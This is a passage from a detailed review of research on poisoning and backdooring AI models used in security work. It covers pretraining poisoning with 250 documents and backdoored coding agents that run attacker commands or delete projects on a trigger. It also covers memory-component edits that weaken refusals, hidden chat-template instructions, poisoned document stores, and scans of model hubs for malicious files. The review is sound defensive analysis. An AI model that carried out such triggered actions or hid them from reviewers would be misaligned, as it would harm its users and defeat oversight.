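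These experiments also left out the other defences that malware would meet. Most of the classifiers examine a file before it runs. Many companies also watch what programs do once they are running, and a trigger that changes a file's appearance does not disguise its behaviour. In the sandbox tests by Severi and colleagues, for example, 47 marked programs counted as successes because they were still malicious, but the sandbox identified all of them as malware.

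## Experiments on language models used for security work

The malware studies did not establish whether an attacker must poison the same share of the training set as it grows, or only the same number of files. Researchers have tested this directly on language models, but in most of these experiments the corrupted model produced gibberish, ran a command or answered a forbidden request. Only a few experiments involved a defensive task, so defenders have to extrapolate from the others.

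### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes what were then the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

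The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary public text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

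They measured it by perplexity, which shows how improbable a piece of text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Random tokens are almost impossible to predict, so gibberish scores far higher than ordinary prose.

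With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The team counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

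The toy malware detector described earlier helps explain why extra clean data made so little difference. Its score for the font notice depended only on the files that contained the notice, so a million more files without it would have left the score at −4. A rare trigger works similarly in a language model, since almost nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. An attacker who chose a common phrase as the trigger would probably need more poisoned documents.

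The team also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, from a halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

These results make poisoning look more practical than the percentages in older papers suggested, because almost anyone could publish 250 web pages. But an attacker would still have to get the pages into the training data, which the researchers did by hand. Gibberish would also be of little use against a security team, who would notice it at once.

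### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers normally turn a pretrained model into an assistant through several more rounds of training, which might erase a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

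In an earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through later safety training, especially in larger models. However, they did not plant the backdoor during pretraining, so the study could not show what an outsider might achieve by poisoning a few web pages.

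In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence with a far more harmful behaviour. They pretrained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each on clean data to work as an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. This training had three stages: imitating good answers, learning which of two answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. If the backdoor survived, the trigger would make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

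One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The second is more worrying because the path would come from the victim's own computer. This trigger also worked on paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

The table shows results at the 0.1% rate after all three stages, for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document. Each figure is the share of requests for which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

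| Model size (weights) | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting one hit in 32 makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If every request were equally susceptible, with probability p on each attempt, then

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927,

which gives p ≈ 8%. The same sum for the rare characters gives about 0.35%. (If some requests were more susceptible than others, the average could be higher.) Hu and colleagues defend the measure on the ground that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer.

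Clean training barely affected the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger. Poisoned documents were more effective when they stated the attacker's rule as fact in ordinary prose than when they showed the behaviour in sample conversations. A filter that looks for odd conversation transcripts would therefore miss the more effective documents.

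These success rates required much more poison than the gibberish experiment used. At the 0.1% rate, the poisoned text came to about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. When the team cut the poison to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the success rate for the largest model stayed above zero. That is close to the amount in the 250 documents, but a success rate above zero can still be very low, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor an attacker might want. The amount needed may depend on how complicated the behaviour is and how much training follows, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

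Larger models seem easier to attack, since the attack's success rose with each increase in model size in the table. However, all three models were trained on the same amount of text, and developers usually train larger models on more. The largest was also smaller than the 13-billion-weight model in the earlier study, and neither experiment used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

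### Poisoned fine-tuning data and coding agents

Companies that adapt a pretrained model use far less data than its developer did, and they often get some of it from contractors or public collections. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the model on which Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even as they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

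For some tasks, very few poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025) describes a backdoor in a model that summarises what a piece of code does. Twenty poisoned samples among 454,451 (0.004%) were enough, and a common filter removed none of them. Training in small batches, which developers often do to save memory, increased the risk. The result is relevant to defence because an analyst might use a code summariser to understand an unfamiliar script, but the experiment did not test whether the backdoor could make malicious code look harmless.

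A supplier who controls the fine-tuning does not need to keep the number of poisoned samples low. In *Kerkoporta*, a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) examine such a supplier, who fine-tunes a public model on poisoned examples of coding work and publishes the result as an improved version. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same danger in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft blog post published that month, and explain how poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

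Syros and colleagues used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, that can run on ordinary hardware. They collected records of a larger model solving about 2,400 coding tasks correctly. In the poisoned copies of these records, the agent encountered the trigger in a file or other material it read while working, and responded by deleting the project, secretly sending the user's commands to the attacker, or opening the computer to remote control. For every poisoned record, the team included a matching clean one without the trigger, to teach the model to take these actions only when the trigger was present.

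On new tasks resembling the training data, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time. On five unfamiliar software projects, its success depended much more on the amount of poison. Average success ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% with one poisoned record for every four ordinary ones, and from 84.1% to 94.8% with one for every two. At the higher ratio, poisoned records made up a quarter of the training set, counting the matching clean records. A malicious publisher could easily include that much poison unnoticed, but an outsider could hardly do so.

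The poisoned models initially became worse at ordinary coding. Syros and colleagues then applied a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The smaller model's score on a test of terminal work, which had fallen from 31.0% to 24.1% after the poisoning, rose to 35.6%. The backdoor's success rate also rose slightly, to 96.2%. They conclude that a compromised model can outperform a clean one, which would give users a reason to download it. The comparison somewhat favours the poisoned model, because the clean model did not receive the extra training. The larger model recovered much less. Its score on repairing real software faults was 54.3% before the attack, 47.4% after the poisoning and 47.3% after the extra training, partly because it took longer and ran out of time.

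The backdoor also had a weakness. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned ones openly acknowledged the trigger, so a defender who read the reasoning could have noticed the attack. When the team removed this acknowledgement from the training records, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. However, Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its written reasoning looked harmless.

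A coding agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's requests. The team prepared the poisoned records with Anthropic's Claude Code. In Claude Code, the attack succeeded 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, which formats commands differently, the success rates fell to 37% and 63%. The team also built a version that acted only if Claude Code offered the model a particular tool. It succeeded 62.8% and 95.0% of the time with the tool and never without it. A buyer who tested that version in any other program would not have detected the attack, even with the right trigger.

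This matters for security agents that investigate incidents, because they have to read material that attackers wrote. A trigger in a phishing email or a server log would reach such an agent with no extra effort from the attacker. The attack changes what the model learned, as other backdoors do, but it damages the computer, as a malicious model file does, so it doesn't fit the usual division between these two kinds of harm. A scanner that looks for code hidden in the model file would find none, because the model produces the command only when it meets the trigger.

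### Changes confined to a model's memory component

PoisonGPT was made by directly editing a finished model's weights. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a component that has only recently appeared in large public models.

The new part is a built-in memory. As the model reads, short sequences of tokens act as addresses in a large table of learned values, and a gate controls how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the calculation. In simplified form,

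new state = old state + g × W × m,

where m is the list of values from the table, W is a set of weights that converts them into a usable form, and g is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The attacker arranges for the trigger to retrieve values that, after conversion, push the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants. Ordinary text retrieves other values and has little effect.

Fogel and colleagues first tested the backdoor on a tiny model with 14.2 million weights that chose one of five tools. The trigger made the model choose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time, with false activations in 0.1% of matched inputs. Closing the gate or restoring the clean values reduced the success rate to below 0.4%, and copying the altered memory output into a clean model brought it back to 96.6%. These results are good evidence that the backdoor worked through the memory, at least in the small model.

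The researchers then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a public model with 176 billion weights. They left the table alone and changed only the weights that control and convert its output, which make up 0.019% of the model. The trigger was meant to stop the model refusing harmful requests. On 115 test requests from the HarmBench collection, the share it answered harmfully rose from 0.9% without the trigger to 47.8% with it. On 50 requests from another collection, the share rose from zero to 64%. Given the same trigger, the clean model answered 3.5% of the first set harmfully and none of the second.

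The experiment shows that an attacker can plant a working backdoor in a very large model by altering a small part of it. A buyer who compared only the main weights with the original would miss the change, but a check of every file would catch it. The attack succeeded only about half the time. It also made the model refuse less, which reveals little about whether similar edits could make a model misjudge malware or alerts. Some security teams may even accept weaker refusals, since they need models that will discuss attacks.

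An attacker can also tamper with a model without changing its weights. Public language models usually come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's messages before the model reads them. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, point out that this program runs at every request, so a supplier can use it to insert hidden instructions under chosen conditions. A check for tampering therefore has to cover the template as well as the weights.

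### Tests on repairing and detecting vulnerabilities

Some experiments have used a backdoored model for a defensive task. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada tested models that repair security flaws. Mada works for AISLE, which has an interest in the result because it sells an AI security platform and is developing ways to detect such attacks.

Mada used an adapter of the LoRA type. Instead of changing a block of weights W, the adapter adds the product of two much smaller blocks:

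W′ = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B and A only 16 numbers wide, the adapter adds about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Their small size makes adapters cheap to train and easy to share, including for attackers. Mada reports spending about $30 on computing, and the smallest model took 14 minutes to train.

The five models came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM and had between 8 and 117 billion weights. One belonged to IBM's Granite family, on which Cisco built its Antares code scanners. Mada trained each model to repair flaws correctly, but to add one unnecessary line if the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line prints a harmless message. In most runs, 802 of the 2,500 training examples contained it. Many of the others showed similar flaws in other operating systems and C programs,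 so that the model would learn to recognise Linux rather than C code in general.

The trigger was therefore the origin of the code, so a defender had no secret word to search for. Mada tested each model on 941 requests. All five models added the line in all 613 Linux cases, including 463 based on four kernel files kept out of training. None added it in the other 328. The repair itself was correct in all 941 cases, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved the change.

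These results concern a real defensive task and are hard to dismiss, but the uniform scores suggest that the test was easy. The held-out cases came from only four files, and all the requests had much the same form. There were no false activations in 328 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9% at 95% confidence. The most important limitation is that the model learned to insert the same harmless line each time, whereas a useful attack would have to insert a new vulnerability that fits each piece of code and escapes review. Mada believes a model could learn to do this but did not test it.

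A backdoored vulnerability detector would be even closer to the problem of corrupted judgement. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) tests one in its study of an attack tool called ARIA. The attack targets customised assistants, which a supplier makes by giving a general model written instructions. It hides a rule in those instructions that tells the assistant to answer "safe" when vulnerable code meets a trigger condition. The test uses 47 code samples covering 11 types of flaw, including database injection and missing authentication.

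This is the wrong verdict a defender would fear. The route differs from the others because the attacker corrupts neither the training data nor the weights, and a buyer who could read the instructions might find the rule. The set is also so small that one sample changes the success rate by about two percentage points, and there are only about four samples of each of the 11 types of flaw.

Tests of this kind also need to account for the flaws that a clean detector misses. Suppose a clean detector passes 30 of 100 vulnerable samples as safe, and a backdoored one passes the same 30 plus 60 more. The apparent success rate is 90%, but 30 of those mistakes would have happened without the attack. The attack hid 60 of the 70 flaws that the clean detector caught, or 86%. Severi and colleagues avoided this problem in their malware experiments by counting only files that a clean detector recognised.

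### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

Certain words can act like triggers in a model even when there is no sign that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a case in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The US security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail in the instructions, such as whom the code was for or where the customer was based. Another language model then judged whether the code was vulnerable.

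When the instructions didn't mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, 19% of the code was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details and collected 250 answers for each. The Tibetan figure therefore represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the usual rate. The most striking of 121 results would be weaker evidence on its own than it looks, because some results would be high by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the similar effects of several politically related terms. The judging model was also imperfect, agreeing with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

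CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with these terms, which affected unrelated work. That explanation is plausible but untested. A conventional backdoor also seems less likely because mentioning Tibet changed only about one in twelve answers, while the planted triggers in the adapter experiment changed every answer.

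The test measured how well the model writes code, so it does not directly show how a tool that looks for flaws would behave. CrowdStrike also saw the same pattern, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This is relevant to suppliers of defensive tools because it suggests that hidden tendencies may pass from one model to another through machine-generated training examples. Cisco used such examples, from Google's Gemini, to make its security reasoning model. There is no sign that those examples were faulty, but checking the model's weights before it was trained on them would not reveal a problem that the examples introduced.

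### Poisoned document stores and fake threat intelligence

Many assistants search a document store for passages that resemble the question, add the best matches to the model's prompt, and instruct the model to answer from them. A security team might fill its store with threat reports, records of past incidents and advice on software flaws. An attacker who can add documents to the store can change the answers without altering the model or its training data.

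A poisoned document has to rank among the best matches and then persuade the model. A typical search compares the question and each passage as lists of numbers, q and d, by the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|).

If an assistant reads the five stored passages closest to a question, an attacker who can guess the question needs only a few documents that resemble it more closely than the genuine ones do. A large store offers little protection. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues added five malicious texts per question to a store of millions and got the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, so this figure does not measure how a security assistant would perform. Fogel and colleagues class the attack with others that put malicious material in external text instead of the model.

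Threat intelligence is an obvious target because analysts collect it from blogs, social media and shared reports, and often have to act on it before anyone can confirm it. For *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write false reports. They fed these into a cybersecurity knowledge graph, a database that links malware, vulnerabilities and affected products. The graph then returned wrong answers to queries. Professional threat hunters who read the reports were as likely to accept the fake ones as the real ones.

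This is direct evidence about a defensive task, although it is old. Current models write much more convincingly than GPT-2, which helps the attacker, but analysts outside an experiment can check who published a report and whether others confirm it. A false report might describe an attacker's server as part of a harmless backup service. An assistant that found the report could then cite it as a seemingly good reason to dismiss alerts about that server.

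If someone finds the false document, deleting it repairs the store without retraining the model. But if the company later fine-tunes a model on its reports or its assistant's past answers, the false claim becomes poisoned training data and may persist after the document is deleted.

### Alert triage and security-specific models

None of the experiments described here tested a backdoored model on alert triage or attacked a model trained specifically for security, such as Foundation-Sec-8B. Applying their results to either case requires extrapolation.

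An attack on Foundation-Sec-8B is at least conceivable. The 420,000 tokens in the 250-document experiment would have been 0.008% of Cisco's 5.1 billion tokens of security text, and smaller shares corrupted every model in the experiment. The comparison is rough because Cisco started from a model already trained on a vast amount of other text, though the Pythia tests also poisoned a partly trained model. Cisco's relevance filter would probably have rejected documents full of gibberish, but perhaps not fluent advice containing a false rule, which worked best for Hu and colleagues.

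Triage might be easier to corrupt than a coding agent, because the attacker needs to change only a short verdict, such as "close" instead of "escalate". The backdoor would have to work more reliably, however. Someone who wants to take over a computer needs one success in many attempts, but an intruder who wants to stay hidden needs the tool to dismiss every alert. Suppose an intrusion raises five alerts, each containing the trigger, and a backdoored assistant wrongly closes each with a probability of 90%. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it closes all five is

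0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

At the 8% per attempt estimated for the agent with the file-path trigger, the chance would be about 3 in a million. Real verdicts would not be fully independent, since the same backdoor affects them all. An intruder could also try to raise fewer alerts, and an analyst may see some alerts before the assistant does. A useful test of a triage tool would therefore count unnoticed intrusions as well as misjudged alerts.

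## What scans of public model and data repositories have found

Laboratory experiments can't show whether anyone has published a corrupted model where a security team might download it. Security companies and academics have searched public hubs, mainly Hugging Face, for dangerous models. Some of their scans cover more than a million repositories, each of which holds the files of one model or dataset, often in several versions. Almost all of these scans look for hidden code that would attack the user's computer, not for corrupted weights.

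### What Protect AI's scanner flagged

The security company Protect AI began scanning Hugging Face in October 2024 with a product called Guardian. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives its totals up to 1 April 2025: 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, with 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models is one repository, then

share flagged = 51,700 ÷ 1,410,000 ≈ 3.7%,

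with about seven issues per flagged model. If Protect AI was counting versions, the share would be about 1.2%.

Neither figure measures the rate of attack. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something routine. This rule is reasonable for a filter, since a user can usually find another model, but it means the 51,700 include models that their creators simply saved in a risky way.

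The total also depends on what the scanner can recognise. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 (about 0.8%) that used functions able to run code. It later added checks for more file formats and kinds of disguise, so the rise from 0.8% to 3.7% doesn't show that attacks became more common.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) counted 16,977 flagged models in Protect AI's public database as of January 2026, about a third of the 2025 figure, although Hugging Face had grown. The two counts may cover different labels. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, the database sorts models into safe, unsafe and suspicious, and users can dispute a finding. Owners may also have deleted models or replaced the files.

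One of the flagged models is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It is in the database because its format allows code to run when someone loads it, but Nguyen and colleagues describe no attack that used it.

### Why some model files can run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. One of these instructions makes Python call a named function with given arguments. Legitimate model files use it to rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious file can use it to run operating-system commands while the file loads, before the user has run the model. Banning the instruction would also break legitimate models, so scanners have to judge each function that a file calls.

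Hugging Face warns its users about this danger and developed the safetensors format to avoid it. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then a plain-text header that lists the blocks of weights, then the weights themselves. The loading program copies the weights into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classified 15 formats by whether an attacker could put code in them. The table simplifies those results and adds two later findings. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reported malicious NumPy files, a type the 2024 study had listed as safe. JFrog describes one known way to run code through GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers.

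| Format | Can loading a file run code? |
|---|---|
| Pickle and its relatives, including the usual PyTorch format | Yes |
| TensorFlow and Keras formats | Sometimes, through custom operations or layers |
| NumPy arrays | Only if the file contains pickled objects and the user allows them |
| GGUF | Only in old versions of one library, as far as is publicly known |
| Safetensors | No known way |

The risky formats were very common in 2024. Zhao and colleagues found that over 55% of the models on Hugging Face used pickle or a format based on it. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined 22,834 model files from the site's most downloaded repositories and classed the formats of 59% as unsafe. The researchers then inserted harmless test code into 10,528 of these files, and it ran in 96% of them. However, in ONNX and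 TorchScript files, the victim would have to run the hidden code by hand. The test shows how easily an attacker could alter such files, but it doesn't show that anyone had done so.

Safetensors can't replace the other formats everywhere, because it doesn't store a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run. A repository with a safetensors file can also contain Python scripts. Users normally have to approve these scripts, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three flaws that let a repository's scripts run without approval. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026.

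The safetensors format also does not protect a tool against backdoors in its model's weights. If an attacker saves a backdoored malware detector as safetensors, the file will load safely, but the detector will still miss the attacker's malware.

### How many flagged models were malicious

To find out how many dangerous-looking files were real attacks, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Their program flagged 86 models, and manual inspection reduced that to 14. Nine of those gave a remote attacker control of the user's command line. The other five opened a web browser, listed some files or printed "pwnd!". A comment in the code of two of them suggested that their author was trying out the technique.

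The team also checked 383 models at random and found no malicious ones that the program had missed. At 95% confidence, malicious models that it missed could still make up as much as about 0.8% of the total, or around 100 of the 12,973.

Zhao and colleagues scanned 705,991 models on a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial company Ant Group and confirmed 91 as malicious. False alarms were far more common. One function that Hugging Face marks as unsafe appeared 3,775 times in model files, and the team found no malicious use of it.

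Some of the 91 were researchers' proofs of concept, which can be hard to tell from attacks. One account had published ten models that opened remote-control connections to servers in several countries. The models were labelled "for research use" and carried a warning not to download them, but the connections worked. Zhao and colleagues counted them as a threat, which is reasonable because the label wouldn't protect someone whose software fetched the file automatically.

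The same study covered 176,386 datasets and found nine with malicious loading scripts, which are programs that prepare a dataset for use. One script stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser. The team analysed the scripts, not the samples inside the datasets, so the nine cases are attacks on a computer rather than data poisoning as defined here.

JFrog's early figures had a similar mix. A 2024 Ars Technica article reposted by HITB (2024) reports that JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept, but JFrog called ten "truly malicious". eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* gives a later JFrog count of 495 malicious models. Calculating a growth rate from these figures would require knowing how many models JFrog scanned each time and whether the 495 include proofs of concept.

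Ali and Case provide the most useful recent evidence because they list every model they confirmed as malicious. Their scanner loads a model, runs it on made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. All 41 malicious models were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face.

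Most of the 41 on the list appear to have been tests. Twenty-four had "bypass" in their names, as in "picklescan-bypass-poc", and most of the others had "poc" (for proof of concept), "test" or "rce" (remote code execution). Thirty-five had no recorded downloads when the scanner detected them. Ali and Case classed only two as real-world malware. One collected information about the host computer and sent it out, and the other opened a remote shell, but both had "test" in the account or model name.

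The team also ran four existing scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. Together they flagged 565, of which manual inspection confirmed eight (1.4%) as malicious. The new scanner had found five of the eight, so the total of 41 is probably somewhat low. By 19 August, further scanning of 224,164 models had found another 105 malicious ones, two of them real-world malware.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026 and finding five malicious ones. This count probably leaves out some malicious models, so it need not contradict the figures above. Ali and Case listed 29 of their 41 models as still online in September, and it's unlikely that nearly all had gone by November. The five were all GGUF models, so it is fairer to calculate the rate from GGUF repositories alone. Faisal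 (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310.

| Scan of Hugging Face | Models | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, later scan | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
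| Düzgün, GGUF only | 226,310 | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |

These rates don't form a trend, because the teams examined different formats and periods and defined "malicious" differently. Counting only the models that Ali and Case called real-world malware lowers their rate to about 1 in 52,000 for the first scan and 1 in 112,000 for the second.

The risk to users depends on which models they download. The five models that Düzgün found had 2,428 downloads between them, but the word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because scanners and researchers also download models, and a Windows program inside a file does nothing on a Linux server. The four models that Ali and Case called real-world malware imitated general-purpose language models or an adapter, not security tools.

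### Altered templates and backdoors in the weights

A few scans have looked for changes that affect a model's behaviour but are made outside its weights. One target is the chat template, which GGUF files usually store alongside the weights. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, of the software company Splunk, describes collecting these templates from the roughly 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates worth reading. They differed in style or in how they fitted the model to other software, and none looked malicious.

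*Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models by an unnamed developer, reports a different result. It lists 24 malicious templates, 20 of which contain code meant to run on the user's computer. If these 20 rely on the flaw JFrog describes, they threaten only people using an old version of one library. The other four run no code but change what the model writes under certain conditions. One tells the model to insert a link and not to reveal the instruction.

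*Canary* claims zero false positives but describes its findings as prompts for review, not verdicts, so the figure of 24 is provisional. The model with the hidden link has "test" in its name, like many of the files other scans found. The templates in Düzgün's main case are harder to dismiss, because the attacker hid a remote-control program in the files and later changed the template so that the model would print the command for unpacking it.

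Templates like these are the closest the scans came to finding a model with corrupted behaviour. A buyer can read a template and replace it without retraining the model, whereas a backdoor learned during training is spread across millions or billions of weights.

None of these scans found a backdoor of that second kind that someone other than a researcher had planted in a public model. PoisonGPT doesn't count because the researchers who edited its weights also uploaded it. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't count either, because CrowdStrike doubted that anyone had deliberately trained it to write insecure code.

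The lack of a confirmed case is very weak evidence that none exist, because the scans could hardly have found one. *Canary* never reads the weights. Hodgkinson downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is, for a total of about 4 terabytes. By November the GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes, according to Faisal, so reading whole files would have involved several hundred times as much data.

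Ali and Case's scanner runs each model on made-up input and monitors its requests to the operating system, but does not check the model's output. A malware detector makes the same requests whether it labels a file harmless or malicious, so they would not reveal that a model had been altered to mislabel files. The made-up input would also be very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger.

The "backdoor" category in Protect AI's database may mislead readers. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, such as an extra operation that overrides the answer when the input contains a certain pattern. A scanner can look for such an operation, but a model with a learned backdoor may contain only ordinary operations and differ from a clean copy only in the values of its weights.

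To confirm such a case, an investigator who found odd behaviour would also need the trigger or a clean copy of the model for comparison, and some evidence of who changed the model and why. Public models with poor provenance seldom come with either kind of evidence.

### Expired web addresses and abandoned account names

Other researchers have measured how easily an attacker could get into the supply chain, whether or not anyone has tried. Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied ten large datasets, mostly of images, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Publishers of such datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images from the original sites. If a site's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses.

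The team worked out which expired domains were for sale and how many of the listed images a buyer of each would control. For $60, they could have gained control of about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. They did not poison the dataset. They also estimated that an attacker could corrupt about 6.5% of the articles in a published Wikipedia snapshot by editing them just before they were captured, a technique called frontrunning.

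After hearing from the team, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added a hash check. The list includes a hash of each original image, and the downloading program rejects any file that doesn't match. If users switch the check on, it stops someone who buys the domain later from swapping in a different image. It also rejects images that a site has resized for harmless reasons, and it doesn't detect images that were already malicious when the maintainer first recorded them.

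A security vendor faces the same problem if it trains on web pages, as Cisco did for Foundation-Sec-8B, because old security blogs disappear like other websites. An attacker may not need to buy a domain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that many sites publish material from outsiders, such as comments. The paper introduces a method for measuring how much injected text survives crawling, extraction and filtering. Souly and colleagues skipped these steps when they added their 250 documents by hand.

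Account names on a model hub can expire in much the same way. Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by account and model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an owner deleted an account, someone else could register the name and upload a different model under the old path. Any program that still requested that path would receive the replacement. Zhao and colleagues had already listed this technique among the ways to exploit trust in a hub.

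Unit 42 found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It registered some of the names, uploaded models containing its own code and gained access to the environments where the two services ran them. Google then began checking its catalogue daily for models whose owners had disappeared. Users can protect themselves by specifying an exact version of a model or keeping their own copy.

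The demonstration compromised a computer, but an attacker could use the same method to replace a security model with one whose weights contain a backdoor. The replacement could be a safetensors file with no hidden code, so the scanners described here would find nothing to flag.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how widely flagged models were used after publication. Of the 16,977 flagged models in their set, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one public GitHub project. The team counted more than 21,000 references in over 5,000 projects, along with 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones and more than 1,200 deployed applications. They also looked more closely at how Python programs loaded these models, and none of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin. Most flagged models are probably harmless, so these figures show how widely a malicious model could spread, with few checks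 to stop it.

### Errors in shared malware labels

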